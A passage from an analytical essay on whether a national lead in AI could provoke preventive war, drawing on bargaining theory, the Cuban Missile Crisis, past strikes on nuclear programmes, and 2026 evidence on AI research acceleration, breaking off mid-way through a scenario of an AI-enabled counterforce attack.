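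The easiest way for a rival to keep up is to copy the leader. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) treats copying as the best reason to doubt that an AI leader would pull away for good, because other countries can imitate the leader's discoveries instead of making their own. Chinese developers built the model DeepSeek-R1 by adopting and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, even a graph of its performance made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Stopping spies and hackers is hard, and a rival that buys a chip or a robot can take it apart. Forethought concludes that a leader could prevent all this only with a large, coordinated effort, including blocking sales that its own companies want to make.

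A trailing power may also have strengths that take time to matter. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. If the trend of the past ten years continues, top researchers based in China could outnumber those based in the United States by two to one by 2028. Chinese applicants also receive nearly 70% of the world's AI patents, although patent counts are a poor measure of quality. The United States is stronger in capital. If the Chinese government believed these figures, it would have some reason to think its position might improve, and a state that expects to recover has no motive for preventive war.

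Having allies also helps a country that is behind. In Forethought's analysis, a country with less than half of world output can't outgrow everyone else if the others trade among themselves. This is less comforting for China than for most countries, because the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

A lead that grows over ten years also gives the two sides time to talk, to build a reputation for keeping their word, and to reach agreements that slow or limit the shift itself. In the experiment by Abbink and colleagues, players fought less often when they could message each other before the game, and also when they played the same partner repeatedly.

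All of this depends on how fast the leader is moving. A reader commenting on the version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* posted to the online forum LessWrong pointed out that leaks, spying and the spread of technology happen at an ordinary human pace. If AI were doing the leader's research, a spy who took six months to steal a design might deliver one that was several generations old. The same reader expected the leader to become much harder to hack as it pulled ahead. A head start of years would then be enough to outgrow the world, and a few months might be enough.

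The trailing power also has to act early. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated competition between a leading and a following economy under a wide range of assumptions. The follower caught up in some runs, while in others a modest lead grew into lasting dominance. The follower's countermeasures achieved much more if it acted while the gap was still small. It could often delay or avoid dominance from ordinary economic growth, but intervention generally did little once an intelligence explosion was under way. The simulations assume that AI can fully replace human labour and that it stays under control, so they show what could happen more than what is likely.

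### Losing without a fight

A slow shift may keep the peace and still be a disaster for the trailing power. In the salami example, the leading power takes 1% of the territory each year. After thirty years the trailing power holds a fifth of the land, and fighting is worth 0.2 × 20 − 4 = 0 to it, no more than handing over the rest. Yet it would not have done better by fighting in any of those years. Fearon explains that nobody would believe a threat of war over a very thin slice.

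The trailing power could foresee all this and would still make concessions. At the start, its future in peace is worth 6 to it, the same as going to war, while a permanently fixed border would have been worth 10. Avoiding war saves the two sides a combined 8, all of which goes to the leading power.

A leader could also become dominant through economic growth, without making demands, threatening anyone or breaking any international norm. Forethought argues that AI could make growth speed up as an economy gets larger, because a country could spend its output on more AI labour to produce still more. In its illustrative equation, an economy that starts at twice its rival's size might be three times as large after 25 years, six times after 40 and eleven times after 45, though the dates depend on an arbitrary constant. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this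 much. But Sytsma finds that a leader could become dominant even without AI that improves itself, if wider use of its systems produced data that made them better, or if it kept reinvesting its profits in hardware.

*The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the US president's annual economic report, asks whether AI could bring a second Great Divergence, like the one in which industrialising countries grew much richer than the rest of the world. It also describes the administration as laying the groundwork for American AI dominance. A rival government could read this as a forecast of its own decline, but one that sets no deadline for acting.

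Whether a gradual lead ends in subjection depends on how well resources convert into military power. Fearon finds that if a small gain in resources greatly improves a state's odds of winning a war, the side that starts ahead eventually eliminates the other or nearly does. If the gain improves the odds only slightly, concessions slow and then stop at a stable division. Nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike have much the same effect, because they let a far poorer state make conquest ruinous. A gradual AI lead that left those weapons working would probably produce an unequal peace in which the trailing power could still refuse the worst demands. If the lead slowly made the weapons less effective, the trailing power might never have a clear point at which to resist.

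The rival might still resist. Fearon mentions Finland and Poland, which both fought much stronger neighbours in 1939 although they could expect to lose. He suggests that such states may hope for outside help or want a reputation for resisting, or that their leaders' interests may differ from those of their citizens.

He also passes on a suggestion from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that people may not think in smooth probabilities. A government may believe that it has a chance with what it holds now but would be crushed if it gave up any more. Steady progress can then produce a sudden decision. An AI lead could grow by one point a month and still provoke an attack in the month when the trailing power's admirals conclude that their submarines are no longer safe.

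## How well does the Cuban Missile Crisis fit, and what did states do in similar cases?

In October 1962 the American government believed it had about two weeks before Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba would be ready to fire, after which bombing them would be far more dangerous. The crisis resembles the abrupt scenario because power was shifting suddenly and little time was left in which an attack could work. The roles only partly match, because the Soviet Union made the sudden move while far behind in nuclear weapons, and the United States considered attacking while far ahead.

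### A shortcut for the side that was behind

Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, puts the American stockpile at about 26,400 nuclear weapons and the Soviet one at about 3,300. The imbalance was greater among weapons that could reach the other side's homeland. The Soviet Union had roughly 42 intercontinental missiles and 160 long-range bombers, which would have had to get past American and Canadian air defences. A Soviet general later recalled that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and his advisers knew they were outnumbered about 17 to 1 in strategic forces.

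Khrushchev had more than 550 shorter-range missiles, which could hit Europe from Soviet soil and the United States from Cuba. Moving some of them to Cuba was quicker and cheaper than building intercontinental ones. According to the Nuclear Museum, he thought this would even up the balance of power and answer the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Brams (2001), in *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis*, adds that Soviet leaders feared an American invasion of Cuba. They expected Washington to put up with the missiles once they were in place.

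So a trailing power with nuclear weapons tried to catch up suddenly and in secret, rather than accept its position or attack. The attempt gave the leader a reason to attack. In AI, the equivalent would be a trailing state stealing the leader's best model or hiding a large project of its own.

### Two weeks to decide

An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and President Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. The JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba* (1996) is a transcript of that evening's discussion. General Marshall Carter of the CIA estimated that the missiles could be fully operational within two weeks. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, warned that trying diplomacy first would almost rule out force later, because attacking missiles that were ready to fire would be so dangerous. Even announcing the discovery could ruin a strike. General Maxwell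 Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the launchers were mobile and could be hidden under trees.

Four days later, on 20 October, the United States was already losing its chance to destroy the missiles before they became operational. According to that day's minutes of the National Security Council (1962), intelligence officers reported that sixteen missiles were operational and could be fired about eighteen hours after an order. Kennedy expected about fifty by mid-December. Taylor argued that this was the last chance to destroy them. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's special counsel, disagreed, arguing that a blockade would stop more missiles from arriving.

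Kennedy's advisers had considered several kinds of attack:

- A strike on the missile sites alone would take perhaps several hundred flights. The Joint Chiefs opposed it because it would leave Soviet aircraft in Cuba able to hit back.
- A wider strike would also hit airfields, aircraft and air defences. The first rough plan called for 700 to 1,000 flights a day for five days.
- An invasion after the air strikes would need between 90,000 and more than 150,000 troops.

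By 20 October the Chiefs had a plan for 800 flights. McNamara thought it would kill several thousand Soviet personnel, probably lead to an invasion and possibly end in general war. He also thought it would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best, leaving about five of the sixteen operational ones. Brams cites an air force estimate of a 90 percent chance of destroying every missile. The advisers therefore disagreed widely about the chance of success as well as the danger of escalation.

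Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October and called a quarantine. It could not stop the missiles already in Cuba from becoming operational, as he had pointed out. But it limited how far power could shift and kept the other options open. He ordered the military to be ready to bomb the missile sites within three days.

### How far did the missiles shift the balance?

McNamara had asked the Joint Chiefs how much the missiles changed the strategic balance. He told Kennedy that they had answered "substantially", and that his own view was "not at all".

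In *The Military Significance of the Soviet Missile Bases in Cuba*, a State Department memorandum of 27 October, Garthoff quantified the Chiefs' side of the argument. He expected 36 to 40 launchers in Cuba, which would let the Soviet Union land over 40 percent more missiles on the United States in a first strike. They would also threaten American bombers, because 40 percent of the bomber force was already within range and the United States had no early-warning radar facing south. A surprise attack would then leave about 15 percent of American nuclear weapons able to retaliate. His figures imply that about 21 percent would have survived without the Cuban bases.

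Yet Garthoff thought it very unlikely that this would tempt the Soviet Union into war, since even 15 percent could do great damage. He worried more that, if nobody stopped the deployment, the Soviet Union could multiply its launchers in Cuba until they threatened the whole strategic balance.

Powell's condition for war helps explain why the advisers disagreed about attacking. The United States was the declining state, because its lead was shrinking. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose that an air strike had a one-in-three chance of leading to a general war that would destroy 90 percent of the stake, and that there would otherwise be almost no loss. The expected loss, d, is then 0.3, and a very patient state should attack only to prevent a power shift of more than about 43 points. If the chance of general war is one in twenty, d falls to 0.045 and a shift of about 5 points is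 enough. Taylor and McNamara could therefore have agreed about the balance and still disagreed about the strike, because Taylor was much less afraid of escalation.

Kennedy feared that Khrushchev would use the missiles in Cuba to put pressure on West Berlin. He was less worried about the military balance. On 16 October he said that the Soviets already had enough weapons to blow up the United States, and that it made little difference where the missiles came from. But the month before, he had said publicly that he would not allow such missiles in Cuba. He remarked that he should have said he didn't care, but he thought that doing nothing after making the threat would increase the risks. A government that publicly vowed never to let a rival build superintelligence could likewise feel bound to act on a threat it regretted making.

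The crisis is a poor test of the idea that power shifts cause wars, because the shift was modest, the leader's reputation was also at stake, and neither side started a war.

### A game with four outcomes

Analysts often compare the crisis to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In the Cuban version, the United States chooses between a blockade and an air strike, and the Soviet Union chooses between withdrawing its missiles and keeping them. If the United States strikes and the Soviet Union keeps its missiles, the result is nuclear war, the worst outcome for both. If the United States blockades and the Soviet Union withdraws, the result is a compromise, the second-best outcome for each. But the compromise is unstable because each side could do better by changing its choice if the other didn't change its own.

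Brams thinks this misstates American preferences. In his alternative below, each pair lists the American ranking first and the Soviet ranking second, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | Soviet Union withdraws its missiles | Soviet Union keeps its missiles |
|---|---|---|
| **United States blockades** | Compromise (3, 3) | Soviet victory (1, 4) |
| **United States strikes** | Strike that looks dishonourable (2, 2) | Strike that looks honourable (4, 1) |

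The compromise is still unstable if each side looks only one move ahead, since the Soviet Union would rather keep its missiles. Brams therefore assumes that the players think further ahead and take turns.

When the blockade began, the missiles were still in Cuba, so the game started at (1, 4). If the United States moved first, it would strike, giving (4, 1). The Soviet Union would then withdraw the remaining missiles, giving (2, 2). The United States could go back to a blockade, but it would expect the Soviet Union to put its missiles back in Cuba, so it would stop at (2, 2).

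Brams explains the withdrawal by showing that the Soviet Union could do better by moving first. If it withdrew its missiles, the game would move to (3, 3). The United States would then have no reason to strike, because a strike would move the game to (2, 2), and the Soviet Union would not respond by bringing its missiles back while under attack. By giving up its best outcome, the Soviet Union could get its second best instead of its third.

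The table implies that Kennedy would rather have bombed the missiles than seen them leave peacefully. That is open to doubt, but the explanation doesn't depend on it, because reversing those two American rankings leads to the same moves. A bigger weakness is that the game counts only the final position, so the players pass through an air strike as if it did no harm, although McNamara expected one to kill thousands. The table also omits general war, the danger that most worried him. The game begins after Kennedy had announced the blockade, so it cannot explain why Khrushchev sent the missiles or why Kennedy didn't bomb them.

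### Threats that leave something to chance

Kennedy could not credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose over Cuba, since the United States would suffer terribly too. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government in this position can still threaten the other side by taking a step that creates some risk of war that neither side fully controls. The other side must then decide whether to go on sharing that risk. A blockade could work this way because a clash at sea could lead to a nuclear war that nobody intended.

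Suppose both countries regard general war as a loss of 100. If Soviet leaders regard withdrawing the missiles as a loss of 10, they should withdraw once the chance of war exceeds 10 percent. If the United States regards leaving the missiles in place as a loss of 20, it should be willing to run a risk of up to 20 percent to get them removed. Such a threat would therefore need to create a risk between 10 and 20 percent, which would make the Soviet Union withdraw the missiles and still be acceptable to the United States.

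Kennedy put the chance of war between one-third and one-half. If he meant a nuclear one, running that risk made sense only if leaving the missiles in Cuba would have been at least a third as bad as nuclear war. That is hard to reconcile with his remark that the missiles made little difference.

Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We Haven't Got But One More Day*, argue that both sides lost control over the risk. Washington's mistake about the Soviet nuclear warheads supports them. American officials, including McNamara, did not believe that the warheads had reached Cuba, but 158 were there by the time of the blockade, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis*. Nearly 100 of these were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have used against an invasion. Norris reports that the Soviet commander in Cuba had permission to use these weapons if the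 Americans landed and he lost contact with Moscow. Khrushchev withdrew the permission after Kennedy's speech on 22 October, though historians disagree about whether he had ever given it.

Pentagon planners later estimated that an invasion would cause 18,500 American casualties in ten days, even without nuclear explosions (National Security Archive, 2012). In the model's terms, the value of d that Kennedy's advisers used when weighing an attack was probably much too low.

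Schelling's idea also doesn't explain well how the crisis ended. In Powell's formal model of it, a crisis can end in victory for one side or in disaster, but not in compromise. Yet on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, and Kennedy agreed not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to take the Jupiters out of Turkey. Eight days earlier, McNamara had told Kennedy that the United States would have to offer something in return, and Kennedy was willing to discuss Turkey later. Fear of losing control may have made both leaders want a deal, but it did not determine the terms.

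### How would an AI crisis differ?

The crisis most resembles a case in which China is behind but suddenly comes close to superintelligence. The United States would then be in Kennedy's position, watching a rival take a shortcut. If the United States were instead about to pull far ahead, China would be more like the Soviet Union before it sent the missiles. The Soviet Union didn't attack in that position, but it also didn't expect to lose its whole nuclear deterrent within months, so its restraint is only weak evidence about how China would behave.

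The Soviet position is more reassuring in another way, because the Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States but still enough to make American leaders fear general war. A large American lead in AI might likewise do little to weaken China's ability to deter an attack, unless it undermined China's second-strike capability.

American analysts recognised the missiles in photographs of Cuba because they had seen the same type in the Soviet Union. Kennedy also valued the pictures as evidence that would convince allies. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the pictures would not show what the AI inside can do. In this respect AI is more like the warheads, which the Soviets kept in vans near the missile sites and the Americans failed to find.

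Governments would also find it harder to judge how long an attack remained possible. A missile becomes operational when its crew can fuel, aim and fire it, and analysts could estimate that date from the progress of construction. Even so, they seem to have overestimated how many were ready. They thought twenty launchers were fully operational on 27 October, but the commander of the Soviet missile troops later put the number of operational missiles at six to eight. No comparable event marks the point at which an AI system becomes decisive, so one government might think it had a year to attack while another thought it had a week.

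A blockade gave Kennedy a less dangerous option than bombing during those weeks. It worked because the missiles that had not yet arrived had to come by sea. Blocking chip shipments would not stop an AI project that already had enough chips, and if its progress came from better software, there might be no shipment to block.

Kennedy also had six days to think before he announced his decision. On the first day he was leaning towards a strike on at least the missile sites. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. They also cite an argument by Kenneth Payne, who studies AI and strategy, that an AI programmed to treat its opponent as perfectly rational might have made mistakes in 1962 that American and Soviet officials avoided.

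Removing the missiles largely restored the earlier balance, and American forces could watch the ships carry them away. Checking was still difficult, and according to the Wilson Center, the two governments argued until 20 November about inspection and Soviet bombers in Cuba. The deal did not cover the short-range nuclear weapons, because the Americans did not know about them. Khrushchev at first meant to leave them there, but removed them in December after deciding that Fidel Castro might not handle them responsibly. An AI developer, by contrast, could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere, and its engineers would still know how to build another.

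The missiles in Turkey made a convenient trade because they were similar to the missiles in Cuba, and the United States could remove them without losing its lead. Such a trade is harder to find in AI, because a concession large enough to reassure the trailing power might have to limit the research that put the leader ahead.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States never attacked Cuba, so the crisis cannot show what happens when a government decides to use force. Governments have faced similar choices whenever a rival came close to building its first nuclear weapon. The first case was the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949.

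The historian Marc Trachtenberg shows in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that support for preventive war was common among senior American officers and officials, not just a few intellectuals such as von Neumann. In August 1950, the year after the first Soviet test, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the government disowned his speech. A few days later, the air force suspended the head of its war college for talking about bombing Soviet nuclear sites. President Truman's advisers had already considered and rejected preventive war that spring in NSC 68, a secret review of strategy.

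The United States held back partly because its atomic monopoly was less powerful than it looked. The country had fewer than a hundred atomic bombs in 1948, and slow bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet fighters. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but they did not think it would make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The United States had also just demobilised, so starting a long war to prevent a future danger made little sense.

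American leaders also thought they had more time. The CIA's best guess in 1949 was that the Soviet Union would have its first bomb in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Many Americans also thought a surprise attack would be immoral. Robert Kennedy raised the same objection in 1962, when he compared bombing Cuba to Pearl Harbor.

How far this applies to AI depends on which of these reasons mattered most. If moral objections held the United States back, they might do so again, but if the main obstacle was a shortage of usable weapons, a leader whose AI could quickly disarm a rival would not face it. A trailing power might also doubt that the leader would show the same restraint.

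### China's bomb

By 1963 Kennedy was worried enough about China's nuclear programme to tell his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against it or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the episode from declassified files in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

The planning continued under President Johnson. In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, argued against an attack. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance in Asia, and that bombing would only delay the arsenal because China could rebuild. In September the president's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one the next month. In the theory's terms, these officials expected a small shift and a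 temporary gain from preventing it.

The Soviet Union later came closer to attacking. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, when China had nuclear weapons but few ways to deliver them. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. No attack followed, and China agreed to border talks that autumn. The question may have been partly a bluff, in which case threatening a preventive attack was more useful to the Soviet Union than carrying one out.

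### Attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israel's leaders wanted to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material over the city. So they had a deadline, as Kennedy did in 1962, but Iraq could not hit back with nuclear weapons.

The attack destroyed the reactor, but whether it worked is disputed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret programme. Iraq was making progress on that programme when the Gulf War began in 1991.

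Israel had more lasting success in Syria. In September 2007 it destroyed a reactor that Syria had been building in secret with North Korean help. Israel said nothing in public for more than ten years, which let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, deny the reactor had existed and avoid retaliating. Syria did not rebuild it. The programme depended on one building and foreign expertise, so a single raid could do much more damage than against a country with its own trained scientists.

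Iran was much harder to set back. Its enrichment plants were in several places, one of them deep inside a mountain, and its engineers knew how to build more. Israel began bombing nuclear sites, military leaders and scientists on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. An early American intelligence assessment was that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. International inspectors could not establish what had happened to Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, on a much larger scale.

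Israel, widely believed to have nuclear weapons, was the stronger side in all these cases and was protecting its lead. A trailing power that bombed the leader's AI programme would be attacking a stronger rival, and a nuclear-armed one in the case of the United States and China, so its motive would be more like Japan's in 1941.

### When states attack nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied what made states more likely to attack another state's nuclear facilities or seriously consider it. They collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state did either, or supported someone else's attack, and compared them with other pairs of states. Their cases include plans that governments dropped, which is useful because a list of actual bombings would leave out cases like China in 1964.

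They found that three things did so: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state seeking the bomb, and opposing foreign policy interests. A new weapon seems to worry governments more when it belongs to an old enemy. Powell's condition has no term for hostility, though a hostile government may expect to lose more once its rival becomes stronger. This suggests that a government could find an AI breakthrough intolerable in a rival even if it would tolerate the same breakthrough in an ally.

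Governments tend to attack programmes that they can reach and that belong to states unable to hit back hard. Syria's reactor was one such target. The success rate of past attacks therefore exaggerates how well an attack on a better-protected rival would work, and statistical methods cannot easily correct for this.

Other cases are missing from the data. A state that expects to be bombed may not start a nuclear programme, or may hide it so well that nobody considers an attack. Researchers also learn about abandoned plans mainly from governments that open their archives, which is partly why they know much more about American discussions than about Chinese or Soviet ones.

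The record of nuclear crises is even harder to learn from, because none has ended in nuclear war. If there had been twenty crises as serious as Cuba, each with a 14 percent chance of nuclear war, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of avoiding war in all twenty. So even twenty peaceful outcomes, many more than the world has had, could not rule out a substantial risk in the next crisis.

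## Would an AI lead arrive abruptly, and could it be decisive?

The Soviet missiles in Cuba became far more dangerous once their crews could fire them. Whether an AI lead would have a similar turning point depends on three curves that can move at different speeds. The capability curve shows what the leader's best models can do. The adoption curve shows how much the state uses them in its laboratories, factories and armed forces. The power curve shows the state's chance of winning a war. The bargaining models use only the power curve, because Δ is a change in the chance of winning, but most published evidence is about capability.

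Steady progress in capability can still produce a sudden gain in power. Suppose the trailing power keeps six missile submarines at sea, and the leader can disarm it only by finding all six at once. As the leader's AI gets better at tracking, its chance of finding any one submarine rises by ten percentage points a year, from 50% to 90% over four years. If each search succeeds or fails independently, the chance of finding all six is 2% at the start, 5% after one year, 12% after two, 26% after three and 53% after four. The last year adds more than the first three combined. The jump would be even sharper if one discovery exposed every submarine of the same design.

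Conversely, a model's capabilities may jump while a country's military power barely changes, because armed forces take years to buy, test and learn to use what the model makes possible.

### How fast are the models improving?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done. It then estimates the longest task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 this length was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. This growth is very fast but still smooth.

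There is also evidence that AI progress is accelerating. METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from the company's own AI. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that a main piece of evidence was a plot of test scores, which became about twice as steep around October 2025. The plot included three internal models better than any the public had seen.

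This looks like the early part of the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, and some forecasters reacted strongly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. They all now expect that during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August the most bullish of them gave this only an even chance before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

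Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually guessed too high. A lead could arrive abruptly because a better algorithm can appear overnight, without a new data centre, though it can leak just as quickly. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, so a rival short of chips could not catch up on stolen ideas alone.

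People disagree about how far to trust the evidence of a speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic complaining that the report "is missing too much". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

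Models are also much weaker where success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports similarly uneven results. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing.

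Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. These skills bear directly on hacking and code-breaking but are less directly useful for running a shipyard or planning a campaign, so a sudden military gain seems most likely to begin with software.

### What is a seven-month lead worth?

Most of the estimates given earlier put the American lead at four to nine months. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), puts it at about seven. How much capability that represents depends on the pace of progress, so a lead can stay the same length in months while the gap in capability grows. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, seven months is about two doublings. When the leader's models can handle 27-hour tasks, the follower's can handle tasks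 of about 7 hours. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the same seven-month lead would leave the follower at about 2 hours.

Before modern chatbots existed, Daniel Kokotajlo, now one of the AI Futures forecasters, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could get far ahead even in a soft takeoff, in which AI progress resembles the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Many people expected a soft takeoff and thought it would prevent such a lead.

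Kokotajlo argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a three-year lead is equivalent to a 30-year one, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of about four months is. A project could build up such a lead by hoarding its own discoveries while using everyone else's, even if the rest of the world combined was more inventive. Spying would stay at its ordinary human pace. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo concluded that even in a soft takeoff, there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

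Kokotajlo later wrote that the argument contained a big mistake, and he recommended leaving the essay out of a collection of the year's best work. A reader who examined his correction thought it changed the conclusion significantly but that the core claim still held. Kokotajlo had also accepted a separate objection that, in a booming economy, a project that sells nothing soon becomes poor compared with rivals that sell their discoveries and reinvest the profits. He suggested that a government could avoid this by taxing the boom to pay for a secret project, which makes the argument more convincing for states than for companies.

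The size of the lead also depends on whether the two sides speed up together. Suppose the trailing power is six months behind when progress becomes ten times faster. If both sides speed up on the same day, the trailing power can do the missing six months of work in about 18 days, and the lead shrinks. But if the speed-up comes from the leader's own models, and the trailing power needs six months to build equally good ones before it can speed up too, the leader does five years' worth of work at the old pace in that time.

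METR's findings look more like the second case, since Anthropic was using internal models that nobody else had. But with a twofold speed-up instead of a tenfold one, a six-month head start brings only a year's worth of work. By the UK's estimate, the gap with openly available Chinese models also narrowed during 2026, which is not what I would expect from a runaway lead.

That closeness might not last. Pimpale suspects the leading AI companies are similar largely because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them. Governments might stop this if AI became a matter of national security. Pimpale is very unsure which country would end up ahead. The longer advanced AI takes to arrive, the more China's greater industrial capacity should help it build chips and power data centres.

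### From better models to stronger armies

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI with electricity in *Engines of Power* (2023). Electricity changed warfare broadly and after a long delay, largely by making whole economies more productive, and it most benefited states with a strong electrical industry. If AI is similar, even a startling new model would shift the balance of power slowly. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre lists institutions that can put AI to use as one of four sources of advantage, alongside data, computing hardware and talent. Being first is often not enough. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but by 1941 the United States and Japan had overtaken it in carrier warfare.

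In his essay for Perry World House, Fearon explains why turning an AI breakthrough into military power would take time. Even if AGI produced a brilliant design for drone swarms, someone would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of small decisions about production, and the armed forces would then face thousands more about how to use the drones. People in different organisations have different goals and information, and a cleverer designer would not change that. He suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever state uses AI to make its defence industry much more efficient, which he sees as mostly a political and organisational problem.

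Physical testing sets another limit. If building and testing prototypes takes up half of a ten-year weapons programme, the programme would still take five years even if an AI did everything else instantly. Pimpale, who is much more worried about sudden advantage than Fearon is, accepts that experiments would eventually become the bottleneck.

These delays are good evidence against a sudden leap in tank, ship or missile production, but weaker evidence against one in software, which a state can copy to every computer it owns in an afternoon. Delay also affects both sides, so a trailing power with a slow bureaucracy may take as long to fix a weakness as the leader takes to exploit it.

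### A discovery that needed no factory

In December 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there. The public first heard of them on 2 December, when American agencies issued a warning, and learned three days later which companies had found them.

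To outsiders, the capability appeared within a week. It may have developed more gradually inside the companies, which say only that they made the discoveries "in recent months" and are withholding the exact dates. Smooth progress can still produce a sudden advantage, because a model that almost finds a flaw is of no use to its owner. Once a model finds a practical attack, every message that relies on the broken method may become readable without anyone having to build a new weapon.

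According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the discovery does not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics, and it poses no immediate threat to the public. The Financial Times reported that it does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The companies have not named the methods it does affect. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but said in a joint statement with two other agencies that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

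Nothing in the announcements suggests that anyone can now take over a rival's nuclear forces. Fearon points out that a government can protect its launch orders by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. A random code used once has no mathematical weakness for an AI to find, though a spy could steal the tables.

A remedy also existed before the warning, in the form of new standards that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to in the first half of 2027. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a state could not count on having such a discovery to itself for long. A state that alone found a weakness and kept quiet might read its rival's secrets for months, which would be a large intelligence advantage but would not stop the rival's missiles.

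### How could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two, or perhaps only months, in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. He thought such a lead could be decisive even against nuclear powers. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage nuclear forces, and missile defence might improve enormously.

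Pimpale describes how such an attack might go without assuming superintelligence. The scenario is set in the mid-2030s, when AI can do most programming and much engineering design. The leader attacks without warning in peacetime, when most of its rival's weapons are in known places. Missiles are in silos, bombers at airfields, mobile launchers in their garrisons, and most submarines in port. The leader has to find only the few submarines at sea.

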